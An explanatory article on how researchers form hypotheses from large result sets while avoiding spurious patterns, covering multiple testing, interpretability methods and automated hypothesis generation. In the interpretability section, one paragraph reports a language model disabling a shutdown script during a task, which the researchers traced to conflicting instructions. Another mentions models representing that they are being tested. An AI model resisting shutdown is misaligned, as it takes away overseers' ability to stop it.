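# How researchers generate hypotheses from large sets of experimental results and avoid spurious patterns

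## Searching many results and the ways a pattern can mislead

Scientists generate hypotheses by looking over results and deciding which patterns are worth explaining and testing. In several fields, there are far more results than people can read. A study of the human genome may compare a million genetic variants between patients and healthy people, a brain scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small volumes at once, and researchers can record millions of quantities from inside a single artificial neural network. Any collection that large contains patterns. Some reflect the thing under study, while others come from chance, from how researchers selected the results, or from the method of analysis, and they can all look alike in a plot or table.

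A spurious pattern is a regularity in the results that does not support the claim researchers draw from it. Most safeguards against spurious patterns come from genetics, brain imaging, particle physics and psychology. Researchers in interpretability, a younger field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have begun to adopt these safeguards.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory analysis, scientists look for hypotheses in data. In confirmatory analysis, they test a hypothesis, choosing both it and the method of analysis before they see the test data. For example, a psychologist doing exploratory analysis might plot forty survey answers against age and notice that one rises. To test this pattern in a confirmatory analysis, she would write it down as a hypothesis, choose a statistical test and recruit new respondents.

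Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, reviewed how psychologists, biologists, clinical researchers and others distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. They found broad agreement that confirmatory work needs a precise hypothesis in advance, and data other than the data that suggested it. It also restricts researchers' freedom to change the design and analysis as they go. Exploratory researchers use that freedom because it raises the chance of an unexpected finding. One study may contain both kinds of work. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, Lange and colleagues argue that most published evaluations of statistical methods are exploratory, though sometimes presented as confirmatory.

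The psychologist needs separate data to test her hypothesis because the climb in her plot may have come from who happened to answer the survey. If it did, the hypothesis will still do well in a test on those same answers, since she wrote it to fit them.

Some statisticians reject a sharp divide between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, points out that a surprise is always relative to some expectation. A researcher who notices a curve on a plot has compared the data by eye with a model that has no curve, much as a formal test would, but usually without stating the model. Gelman advises researchers who are exploring data to make that model as explicit as they can. This is persuasive as a point about technique, but the psychologist still looked first and wrote her hypothesis second, so the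 data that gave her the idea cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

### What a significance test measures

Confirmatory analysis often relies on significance tests. For example, a team might measure how active one gene is in 50 patients and 50 healthy people. The null hypothesis is that the effect being tested does not exist, which here means that the gene is on average equally active in both groups. Even if that is true, the two measured averages will differ a little because the team sampled particular people. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. A false positive is a significant result for an effect that does not exist. With a cut-off of 0.05, an average of one in twenty tests of a true null hypothesis will give a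 false positive.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 common misreadings of these quantities. One is to take p = 0.01 as a 1 percent chance that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation of a p-value starts by assuming the null hypothesis, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. They also point out that the calculation assumes, among other things, that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. If somebody searched many results and picked one that way, its small p-value may reflect only the picking.

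Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size when the effect exists. It rises with the size of the effect and of the sample, and falls as the cut-off gets stricter. A study with 80 percent power misses the effect one time in five. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two such studies of the same real effect will both detect it at best 64 percent of the time, and that only one will detect it 32 percent of the time. Readers may mistake that split result for a contradiction.

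### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Developers don't decide what any of these numbers should stand for when they train the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes much of the field's work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

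The network's individual units, called neurons, are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are quantities they compute from the network's internal activity and which may correspond to a concept such as "Arabic text". A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents this activity using only a few features at a time from a large set.

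Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a compact account of how it works. Call the activations x, a list of numbers. An encoder turns x into a list z of feature values, which can be much longer than x, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. In one standard version, training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute feature values, multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most of the values to zero. Another version keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Both versions are based on the idea that a body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts where its value is highest and describes what they have in common.

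A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a property they have already chosen, such as whether a film review is favourable. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues consider any description of a component a hypothesis until someone validates it, and they complain that people in the field have often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

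### A search through 32,768 features

Suppose a researcher wants to know which features of a sparse autoencoder track sentiment (whether a text is favourable or unfavourable). Her autoencoder has 32,768 features, which is an ordinary size. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, includes versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 features for every layer, and comparable suites range from 16,000 features to 34 million.

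For each feature she compares the average value on favourable reviews with the average on unfavourable ones, and she keeps every feature with p below 0.05. Now suppose that none of the features has anything to do with sentiment. Each test still has a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, so the expected number of apparent discoveries is

32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638

Features that tend to be active together do not change this average, but they make the count vary more from one set of reviews to the next. If the tests were fully independent, the count would fall between about 1,560 and 1,720 in 95% of repetitions. Some false positives would also have p-values far below 0.05. The smallest of 32,768 independent p-values is typically around 0.00003, and the twenty smallest would probably all be below 0.001.

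Even if 100 of the features do track sentiment and each test has 80 percent power, she will find about 80 of them, along with about 1,633 false positives. Fewer than one in twenty entries on her list will be real.

### Five kinds of misleading pattern

Correcting for the number of tests can protect only against patterns that arise by chance. A pattern can mislead in at least five ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

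The pattern may be due to chance. A feature unrelated to sentiment can pass the test because it happened to be high on a few favourable reviews, and the pattern would not appear in new reviews.

A pattern may be real but exaggerated, because researchers selected it for being large. Among a hundred genes with the same modest effect, the top-ranked gene is probably one whose measurement error raised its estimate. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this by its usual name, the "winner's curse", and describes a "lucky" scientist who gets a significant result and an inflated estimate. Low power makes the inflation worse. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* cites an estimate of 8 percent for the median power of neuroimaging studies. At that power, if estimates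 are normally distributed around the true effect, an estimate has to be nearly four times the true effect to reach p = 0.05.

The method may produce the pattern whatever the input. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a reader can often find a plausible theme in the texts that score highest on an arbitrary direction in a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases, in which standard methods gave plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which the standard analyses of the time picked out regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to pictures of people in social situations.

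A pattern may be real but support a different claim from the one the researcher makes. For example, a researcher might find that a probe accurately predicts sentiment from a layer's activations and conclude that the network uses sentiment to produce its answer. The probe shows only that the information is present in that layer.

Finally, the pattern may fit several incompatible explanations equally well. For example, a network may compute an answer along two parallel paths, either of which is enough alone. One team could report the first path as the circuit and another team the second, and both circuits would reproduce the behaviour perfectly. This case lacks identifiability, which holds when the available evidence singles out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic interpretability meets that condition by its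 own criteria.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four types: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity a method estimates and the claim its users make. Chance and exaggeration are both estimation errors, since both start from noise in a finite sample. They are still useful to separate because new data make a chance pattern disappear but only shrink an exaggerated one. Evidence for a different claim corresponds to the mismatch, and a tie between incompatible explanations is non-identifiability.

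Patterns that the method produces regardless of the input do not correspond to any single one of the four. Some are mismatches, as when a probe succeeds because of the words in the text but its users credit the network's training. Misspecification corresponds to none of the five. It means that no explanation of the type being considered fits well, which misleads people mainly when researchers present the best candidate without reporting its error.

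Méloux and colleagues go further and trace the field's failures to a single cause, non-identifiability. That seems right for rival circuits but is less convincing for patterns that arise by chance. Whether a feature is higher on favourable reviews has exactly one correct answer, yet searching through 32,768 unrelated features still gives the wrong answer about 1,638 times.

### What a strict search misses

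The obvious remedy is a stricter cut-off, but that also misses more of the real features. In the case where 100 features do track sentiment, lowering the cut-off a thousandfold, from 0.05 to 0.00005, reduces the expected number of false positives from 1,633 to fewer than two. If the test statistic follows a normal curve, power also drops from 80 percent to about 10 percent, so the researcher finds roughly ten of the real features and misses the other ninety. Those ten also look stronger than they are, because a feature passes only if its measured effect is at least 1.4 times its true effect.

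Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what she will do with the list. Lange and colleagues prioritize sensitivity (finding what might work) in exploratory research and specificity (weeding out false positives) in confirmatory research. If she means to test every candidate on new data, she can tolerate false leads, but she won't test a real feature that she has already thrown out. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* supports leniency by noting that many important discoveries began as patterns nobody had anticipated, which researchers then tested in new data. Even Méloux and colleagues, who want researchers to test interpretability claims with explicit statistical tests, exempt exploratory work from their framework.

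The loose cut-off also has a drawback, because it leaves about 1,713 candidates to follow up. Sharkey and colleagues note that a causal intervention typically requires a fresh run of the model, and that intervening on every feature of a large model can take too much computation to be practical. More than nineteen in twenty of her runs would go to features that have nothing to do with sentiment.

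## How researchers notice patterns and form hypotheses

The researcher with 1,713 candidate features cannot investigate them all, so she must choose a few and decide what they might mean. People still do much of this by eye. They summarise or plot the results, notice a trend or something odd, think of an explanation, and work out what else should be true if it is right. Software can now propose hypotheses too.

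A researcher might plot each feature as a point, with its average value on unfavourable reviews on the horizontal axis and its average value on favourable reviews on the vertical axis. Most points fall near the diagonal, but one is far above it. She reads the reviews on which that feature is highest, finds that they are all enthusiastic, and guesses that the feature tracks praise. If so, it should also be high on a thank-you letter and low on a sarcastic "great job". Either prediction could be wrong, and she can test both on texts she has not yet looked at.

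### Tukey's case for exploratory data analysis

In his 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis*, the statistician John Tukey argued that researchers should explore their data before doing confirmatory analysis. He compared exploration to detective work and confirmatory analysis to a trial, where a court can only weigh evidence that a detective has already found. Tukey thought statisticians had concentrated on confirmation and neglected exploration, but he still considered confirmation necessary after exploration.

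He also argued that a plot may show an analyst something she never thought to ask about, while a test answers only the question she had in mind. Francis Anscombe, another statistician, had demonstrated the value of plotting in 1973 with four datasets of eleven points each. They have the same averages, the same best-fitting straight line and almost exactly the same correlation, about 0.82, but plotting them reveals differences that these numbers miss. The first is a loose upward trend and the second is a smooth curve. The third is a perfect line with one stray point. In the fourth, ten points form a vertical line, and the slope comes entirely from the eleventh, far off to the side.

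Tukey's method was to fit a simple summary to the data, subtract it, and plot the remainder. The sentiment researcher might find that most features are higher on longer reviews. Once she subtracts the effect of length, the link between her feature and sentiment may become clearer, or it may vanish because favourable reviews happened to be longer. Tukey liked summaries such as the median, which a few extreme values barely change, so that an odd point shows up in the remainder.

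### What scientists do with an anomaly

Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, filmed scientists looking at their own data. Two astronomers spent 53 minutes discussing images of a ring galaxy with each other. A physicist spent 15 minutes thinking aloud over the output of his computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The astronomers remarked on 27 things, nine of them anomalous, and the physicist remarked on nine things, four of them anomalous.

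While the same image was on the screen, the two astronomers referred back to each anomaly 7.4 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for each thing they had expected to see. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. All three tended to describe what was odd, suggest a cause, and then check it against the picture.

One anomaly was a region with plenty of gas but apparently no new stars. The astronomers came up with two explanations, adjusted the contrast, made two new images, rejected a third explanation and agreed to "gloss over it". But they returned to it several times, suggested four more explanations, and were still discussing it about 20 minutes after they first saw it. Some of their ideas about other anomalies concerned the observations rather than the galaxy. When they saw no hydrogen in one part of the ring, one of them wondered whether they had recorded too narrow a range of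 velocities to detect it.

The recordings cover only three scientists, which is a very small sample. The astronomers developed five of their hypotheses about anomalies in some detail and looked in the images for evidence on four of them. Like the psychologist's survey answers, those images could rule out a hypothesis but could not independently support one that came from them, which researchers can easily miss in their own work.

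### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In lectures at Harvard in 1903 he set out its form, which in slightly modernised wording is:

1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The first premise depends on the observer because, as Gelman pointed out, surprise is relative to expectation. For example, a feature that is much higher on favourable reviews would not surprise someone who had trained the network to sort reviews.

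The second premise links the hypothesis to the fact, but other hypotheses may also explain the fact. The feature may track praise, or it may track exclamation marks, which enthusiastic reviewers use often. Either would explain the gap between the averages, and so would chance in which reviews were sampled.

For this reason, a common objection is that abduction entitles a researcher to pursue a hypothesis but not to believe it. Read as a deduction, the argument is invalid: rain would make the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained. The probabilities show how large the difference can be. Write P(A) for the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and P(A | C) for its probability afterwards. Then

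P(A | C) = P(C | A) × P(A) / P(C)

Suppose one feature in a thousand tracks praise, every such feature shows the gap, and one feature in a hundred shows the gap overall. Seeing the gap then raises the probability that a feature tracks praise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. This hundredfold increase is a good reason to run a test, but the hypothesis is still probably false.

Peirce concluded only that there was "reason to suspect", so the objection applies not to him but to anyone who stops there and reports the explanation as a finding. Choosing the best explanation from a list does not help much either, because the list contains only explanations somebody thought of. Peirce advised researchers to consider the resources each test would require when they choose among candidates, so an easy test may come first even if its hypothesis is unlikely. The sentiment researcher could delete the exclamation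 marks and run the reviews again in a few minutes.

Peirce's scheme does not explain how anyone thinks of A, since A already appears in the second premise. He thought people come up with it through a talent for guessing. He argued that people could never have acquired any knowledge without minds suited to imagining correct theories (quoted in Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021, *Data bias*).

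### Hypotheses in the laboratory meeting

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He recorded their weekly meetings, where one member presented new results and the others questioned them, and he interviewed the presenters before and after. He relied on recordings because the scientists often could not remember later how an idea had developed.

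Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Only two came from outside biology, and the speakers used both to explain something to colleagues. Popular accounts of creativity favour such distant analogies, like the one between the atom and the solar system. To form hypotheses, the speakers tended to draw analogies to other organisms. For example, a biologist who does not know what a malaria gene does can search a database for a gene with a similar sequence, find one in clams whose function is known, and propose that the malaria gene has the same function. Such searches produced 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms.

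Colleagues also supplied explanations that the presenter had missed. At one meeting, a researcher working on HIV presented five sets of findings and drew eleven conclusions from them. The rest of the lab narrowed, broadened, replaced or rejected seven of those conclusions.

Dunbar was particularly interested in results that went against expectations. Earlier experiments had suggested that people handle these badly. In a 1960 task, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many proposed only triples that fitted their first guess. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Dunbar objected that the task involves no scientific knowledge and that its rule is arbitrary, so it may reveal little about scientists at work.

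He and his student Lisa Baker therefore went through four meetings of one laboratory. Of 70 results, 22 were expected, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from experiments in which nobody had made a prediction. The unexpected results prompted 176 exchanges between members of the group, while the expected ones prompted 23. Twelve of the 18 unexpected results led to new hypotheses, and the presenters made little attempt to explain the unexpected results away.

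A later, larger count looks less favourable to the scientists. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, analysed 12 meetings in three of the laboratories, covering 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions. In 196 of those cases, the scientists first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature. They looked for a theoretical explanation in only 27, or 12 percent of the unexpected results.

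The scientists then followed up 154 of the 223 surprising results, and 84 of them recurred. They offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones for those 84, so the share of explanations that were theoretical rose from 12 to 61 percent.

The two counts probably differ partly because they cover different laboratories. Dunbar chose the laboratory in the first count because it had produced many expected and unexpected findings, while the second count covered what seem, judging by their size, to be the other three. The scientists also had good reason to blame the method first, since 70 of the 154 surprises they followed up did not recur, and they said in interviews that they knew how often experiments go wrong.

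When results came out as predicted, the researchers typically went straight to the next planned experiment. They searched for mistakes only when a result contradicted the prediction, although a wrong incubation temperature can just as easily produce a result that matches it. A laboratory that works this way will leave errors in the results that confirm its predictions.

Fugelsang and colleagues looked for the same caution in 32 students. The students read about a plausible, neutral or implausible mechanism by which a red pill could make people happy, and then saw the outcomes of individual patients. They rated how likely it was that the pill caused happiness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.03 points higher for strong data than for weak data when the mechanism was plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when it was implausible. The influence of plausibility on how students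 used the data was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. The team interpreted this as a sign that repeated evidence reduced the bias. That fits what happened in the laboratories, although some bias may have remained after 40 patients even though it was no longer statistically significant.

### The gorilla in the data

Scientists who already have a hypothesis may also fail to look for anything else. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested this by giving students an invented dataset containing the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, in separate files for men and women. One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women took different numbers of steps on average, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated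 in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. Students without hypotheses were more likely to find it, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034, 33 students). Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", but the ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. For example, if 25 percent of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62 percent of the others did, which is about 2.5 times the proportion.

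The result is also uncertain because the sample is small and seems to leave out students who gave up early. It covers 33 students, while a separate comparison of dropout rates covers 44. Students with hypotheses dropped out more often, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). If the less curious students left one group but stayed in the other, the comparison of the remaining 33 would be biased.

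In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) criticise the experiment on other grounds. They compare it to a magician's trick, in which the experimenters hide something, distract the audience and then reveal what everyone missed. They also argue that a gorilla is irrelevant to a question about exercise and weight, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud is of no interest to a meteorologist. Finally, they argue that everyone recognises a gorilla, whereas a scientific discovery is rarely obvious just from plotting the data.

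In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that they wanted to test whether hypotheses distract people. They used the gorilla only to tell which students had plotted the data. They add that the shape of plotted data does matter to a scientist, since it can reveal clusters, outliers, or a trend that reverses when the data is split into groups.

That reply answers the complaint about magicians but not the one about recognition. The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people often don't plot their data when they have specific questions they can answer without a plot. It did not test whether students who do plot their data are better at spotting a pattern that takes expertise to see. The group with hypotheses also had more work to do, so extra tasks of any kind might have had the same effect.

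The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can explore data without a hypothesis. Felin and colleagues say no, because every choice of what to measure or plot involves some expectation. Yanai and Lercher answer that this definition is so broad that it covers all thinking. They use "hypothesis" to mean an idea that a scientist sets out to test. They do agree that scientists exploring data need a great deal of background knowledge to recognise anything unexpected.

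In 1979 physiologists studying the heartbeat recorded an electric current that behaved so strangely that they called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher cite it as an idea that came from data, since nobody had set out to test for the oddity. One of their critics, Denis Noble, had worked on the theory of that current, and in *Data bias* Felin and colleagues reply that it was funny only in light of an existing model, which predicted that the current would reverse at certain voltages. Many other currents in the body do not reverse, and nobody finds them odd. The critics are right about where the surprise came from, and it is an example of Peirce's first premise. But scientists can have expectations from a model and still explore data freely. The students in the experiment had plenty of expectations about exercise and weight, and the difference between the groups was the list of questions.

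### False insights from charts

Yanai and Lercher acknowledge that exploring data without a fixed question produces many spurious relationships. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen and colleagues (2018) asked people to explore synthetic datasets with a charting tool and report their insights. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real. More than 60 percent of the reported insights were false.

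The exact figure would change with the number of real relationships in the data, as it does for the sentiment researcher's list of features, but the mechanism is more general. If looking for a trend by eye is an informal test, as Gelman argues, someone who looks at forty charts and mentions two has made at least forty comparisons, and readers of the report can't count the ones left out. Analysts can make these informal tests stricter by hiding the real plot among random ones and seeing whether anyone can pick it out.

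### How interpretability researchers explore

Researchers who study neural networks can run an experiment in minutes, so they can both explore and mislead themselves quickly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it (which he calls "understanding"), and writing up the results.

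During exploration, researchers aim to gain information. A project might begin with only a broad question, such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. Nanda recommends that researchers run many quick experiments, plot the results in different ways, keep a document of the most interesting ones, and check often whether they are still learning anything. He thinks newcomers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis, when they have not yet seen enough to form one.

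For Nanda, the understanding stage begins when a researcher can write down a specific claim and say what evidence would count for or against it. One of his examples is the claim that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. To design a test, he imagines that the hypothesis is true and looks for consequences he could check. He thinks the best experiments distinguish between several plausible hypotheses at once. When he gets odd results at this stage, he often goes back to exploring for a while.

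*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends setting a time limit on free exploration in advance, because curiosity can lead researchers to spend months on something fascinating but unimportant. The team aims for two weeks. When the time is up, researchers should look for a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and can show whether their insight holds up. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. They may extend the period only once.

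When a project aims to explain something, the proxy task can be a simple prediction that a certain change to the model or its input will have a certain effect, preferably one visible in the model's behaviour. Suppose researchers think they have found a model's internal representation of being tested. A feature whose top-scoring texts seem to be about tests is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if altering the model's activations along the feature's direction changes how the model behaves in a situation where it would otherwise have suspected a test.

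One project that the team supervised went through all the steps. The researchers compared a language model before and after it was trained to reason at length, measuring how much the two versions differed in predicting each next word. They noticed that large differences were rare and often fell at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders what it has just written. When they let the original model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. They hypothesised that the original model could already backtrack and that training had mainly taught it when to do so. If so, the original model should do well if it writes the text and the trained model only signals when to backtrack. They built this hybrid, and it recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

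In another case, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This surprising result looked alarming because the model might have been trying to preserve itself. After reading the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, the researchers suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, a clearer prompt would solve the problem. When they added a statement that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied every time. A model with a strong drive to survive should have kept resisting at least some of the time.

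Some researchers prefer to explore for longer before choosing a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to it. They needed that direction before they could ask whether holding it at a high value made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks this looser approach works for Lindsey's team because they have excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is almost always something to find.

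Both approaches rest on experience, and nobody has compared them in a controlled way. The two-week limit is a rule of thumb. Google DeepMind also lets researchers choose the proxy task after having the insight, which is reasonable when the task could easily have failed, as the hybrid model could have. But a team that tries ten proxy tasks and reports only the one that worked has run another search, and its success may be due to chance.

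## How software proposes hypotheses from data

A computer can compare every feature in a large dataset with an outcome, but it usually produces a prediction or a list of numbers. Someone has to identify the pattern and put it into words before anyone can test it as a hypothesis. Recent methods use a language model to do this.

In economics, this use of machine learning goes back largely to Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. Demographics and earlier psychological research did not fully account for its predictions. To find out what else in the faces might matter, they showed people pairs of artificial faces that the algorithm scored differently and asked them to describe the difference. The answers suggested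 two characteristics, how well groomed a defendant looked and how heavy the face was, which the researchers could then measure and test.

Peng and colleagues see such cases as a sign that existing theories are incomplete, because a model using all the data predicts better than one limited to factors researchers have already named. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes a growing literature in economics and computer science on closing that gap. Slides from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, recommend that economists use software to discover what to measure and then analyse it with their usual theories and statistics.

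### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. Its method, HypotheSAEs, uses a language model to describe the patterns. One test case is Upworthy, a website that randomly showed each reader one of several headlines for the same article. From each of about 14,000 of these experiments, the researchers took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and looked for features of the wording that predicted which headline did better.

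They first convert each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then they train sparse autoencoders on the embeddings, without using click data. For the headlines, they use two autoencoders with 288 features in total, far fewer than the sentiment researcher's 32,768, because these features only need to cover the concepts found in headlines.

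Next, they select the features that predict the outcome. If y is the list of outcomes, Z the table of feature values and β a list of weights, one for each feature, they minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where N is the number of texts. The penalty is the same kind that can keep an autoencoder's features sparse, but here it pushes the weights to zero. They adjust λ until exactly 20 features have a weight other than zero. For headlines they use a version suited to yes-or-no outcomes, and predict the winner from the difference between the two headlines' feature values.

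A language model, GPT-4o, then describes each selected feature. It receives ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is only weakly active, and must name a concept present in the first group but not the second. It does this three times for each feature. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checks each description against 200 more texts, and the researchers keep the one that best separates the two kinds of text. One resulting description was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

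Finally, the researchers test the descriptions on 4,400 pairs of headlines they have not yet used. GPT-4o-mini marks which of the 20 concepts each headline contains. The researchers then put all 20 concepts into one regression and count a hypothesis as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20 (a Bonferroni correction). This step tests the descriptions alone because it does not use the original features.

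Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses passed. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question or described something good for a community got fewer. The individual effects were weak. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the 20 hypotheses together scored 0.69, and no significant one scored above 0.58 by itself.

### Results against other methods

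Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on the headlines, on restaurant reviews (predicting the star rating) and on speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 (predicting the speaker's party). BERTopic sorts texts into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model some examples and asks it directly for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many were significant on new texts.

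| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam, which scores its hypotheses by having a language model read every training text.

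On real data nobody knows the full list of correct hypotheses, so the researchers also built a test with known answers. They marked Wikipedia articles on any of five topics as positive and checked whether each method could recover the topics. HypotheSAEs recovered two exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three hypotheses were related to the right topic but too broad or too narrow. For example, it proposed New York State routes when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States. Three of NLParam's five hypotheses and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any of the topics.

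Removing the autoencoder and selecting features directly from the embeddings reduced the number of significant hypotheses from 45 to 30, but average predictive performance barely changed, from 0.717 to 0.706. The autoencoder mainly helped by dividing roughly the same information into more distinct pieces that a language model could describe.

### Where errors enter

HypotheSAEs cannot propose a concept if its autoencoder has no feature for it. Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict the outcome at each stage. On the headlines, prediction worsened most, by 0.08 on the same scale, when they replaced the embeddings with autoencoder features. A larger autoencoder did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

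If two features tend to rise together, the selection penalty may keep the one that doesn't influence readers and drop the one that does. Upworthy's random assignment does not solve this problem. It ensures that a difference in clicks is due to the headlines, but Upworthy did not assign surprise itself at random, so a headline that mentions shock may also be vaguer than its rival.

The model that labels the test texts makes mistakes too. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' labels with the majority verdict of three experts on 1,000 social media posts. The models' F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a model finds every instance of a concept and never labels a text with a concept it lacks, ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Random mistakes mostly hide real effects. When the researchers flipped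 20 percent of the labels in their own system, the number of significant hypotheses about headlines fell from 18 to 12. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If a model labels every sensational headline "surprised", the test will support a claim about surprise when the effect is due to sensationalism.

### When the description does not match the feature

The most distinctive risk is that the language model describes a feature wrongly. One feature in the restaurant reviews predicted the star rating. The description "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" accounted for 10 percent of the variation in ratings on new reviews. A vaguer description of the same feature, about management trying to respond to a complaint, accounted for 0.3 percent, which was not significant. Someone who saw only the second description would have concluded that there was no pattern.

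Movva and colleagues repeated this comparison for 20 features, generating ten descriptions of each. For 17 of the features, the best-matching description predicted ratings better than the worst-matching one.

They also prove a limit on how much a poor description can cost. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation S(Z) is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature, ignoring the sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the concept. Then

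S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Precision here is the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept. If the description matches the feature perfectly, δ is zero and the concept predicts the outcome exactly as well as the feature does.

For weak effects, however, the guarantee requires the concept to match the feature very closely. Suppose a feature is active on 5 percent of texts and has a separation of 0.15, and the concept matches it with a precision and recall of 0.8. Then δ is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which is larger than the separation, so the concept might not predict the outcome at all. Precision and recall would both have to exceed about 0.86 to guarantee any effect. The significant headline hypotheses had separations between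 0.09 and 0.26, so the test on new texts is necessary.

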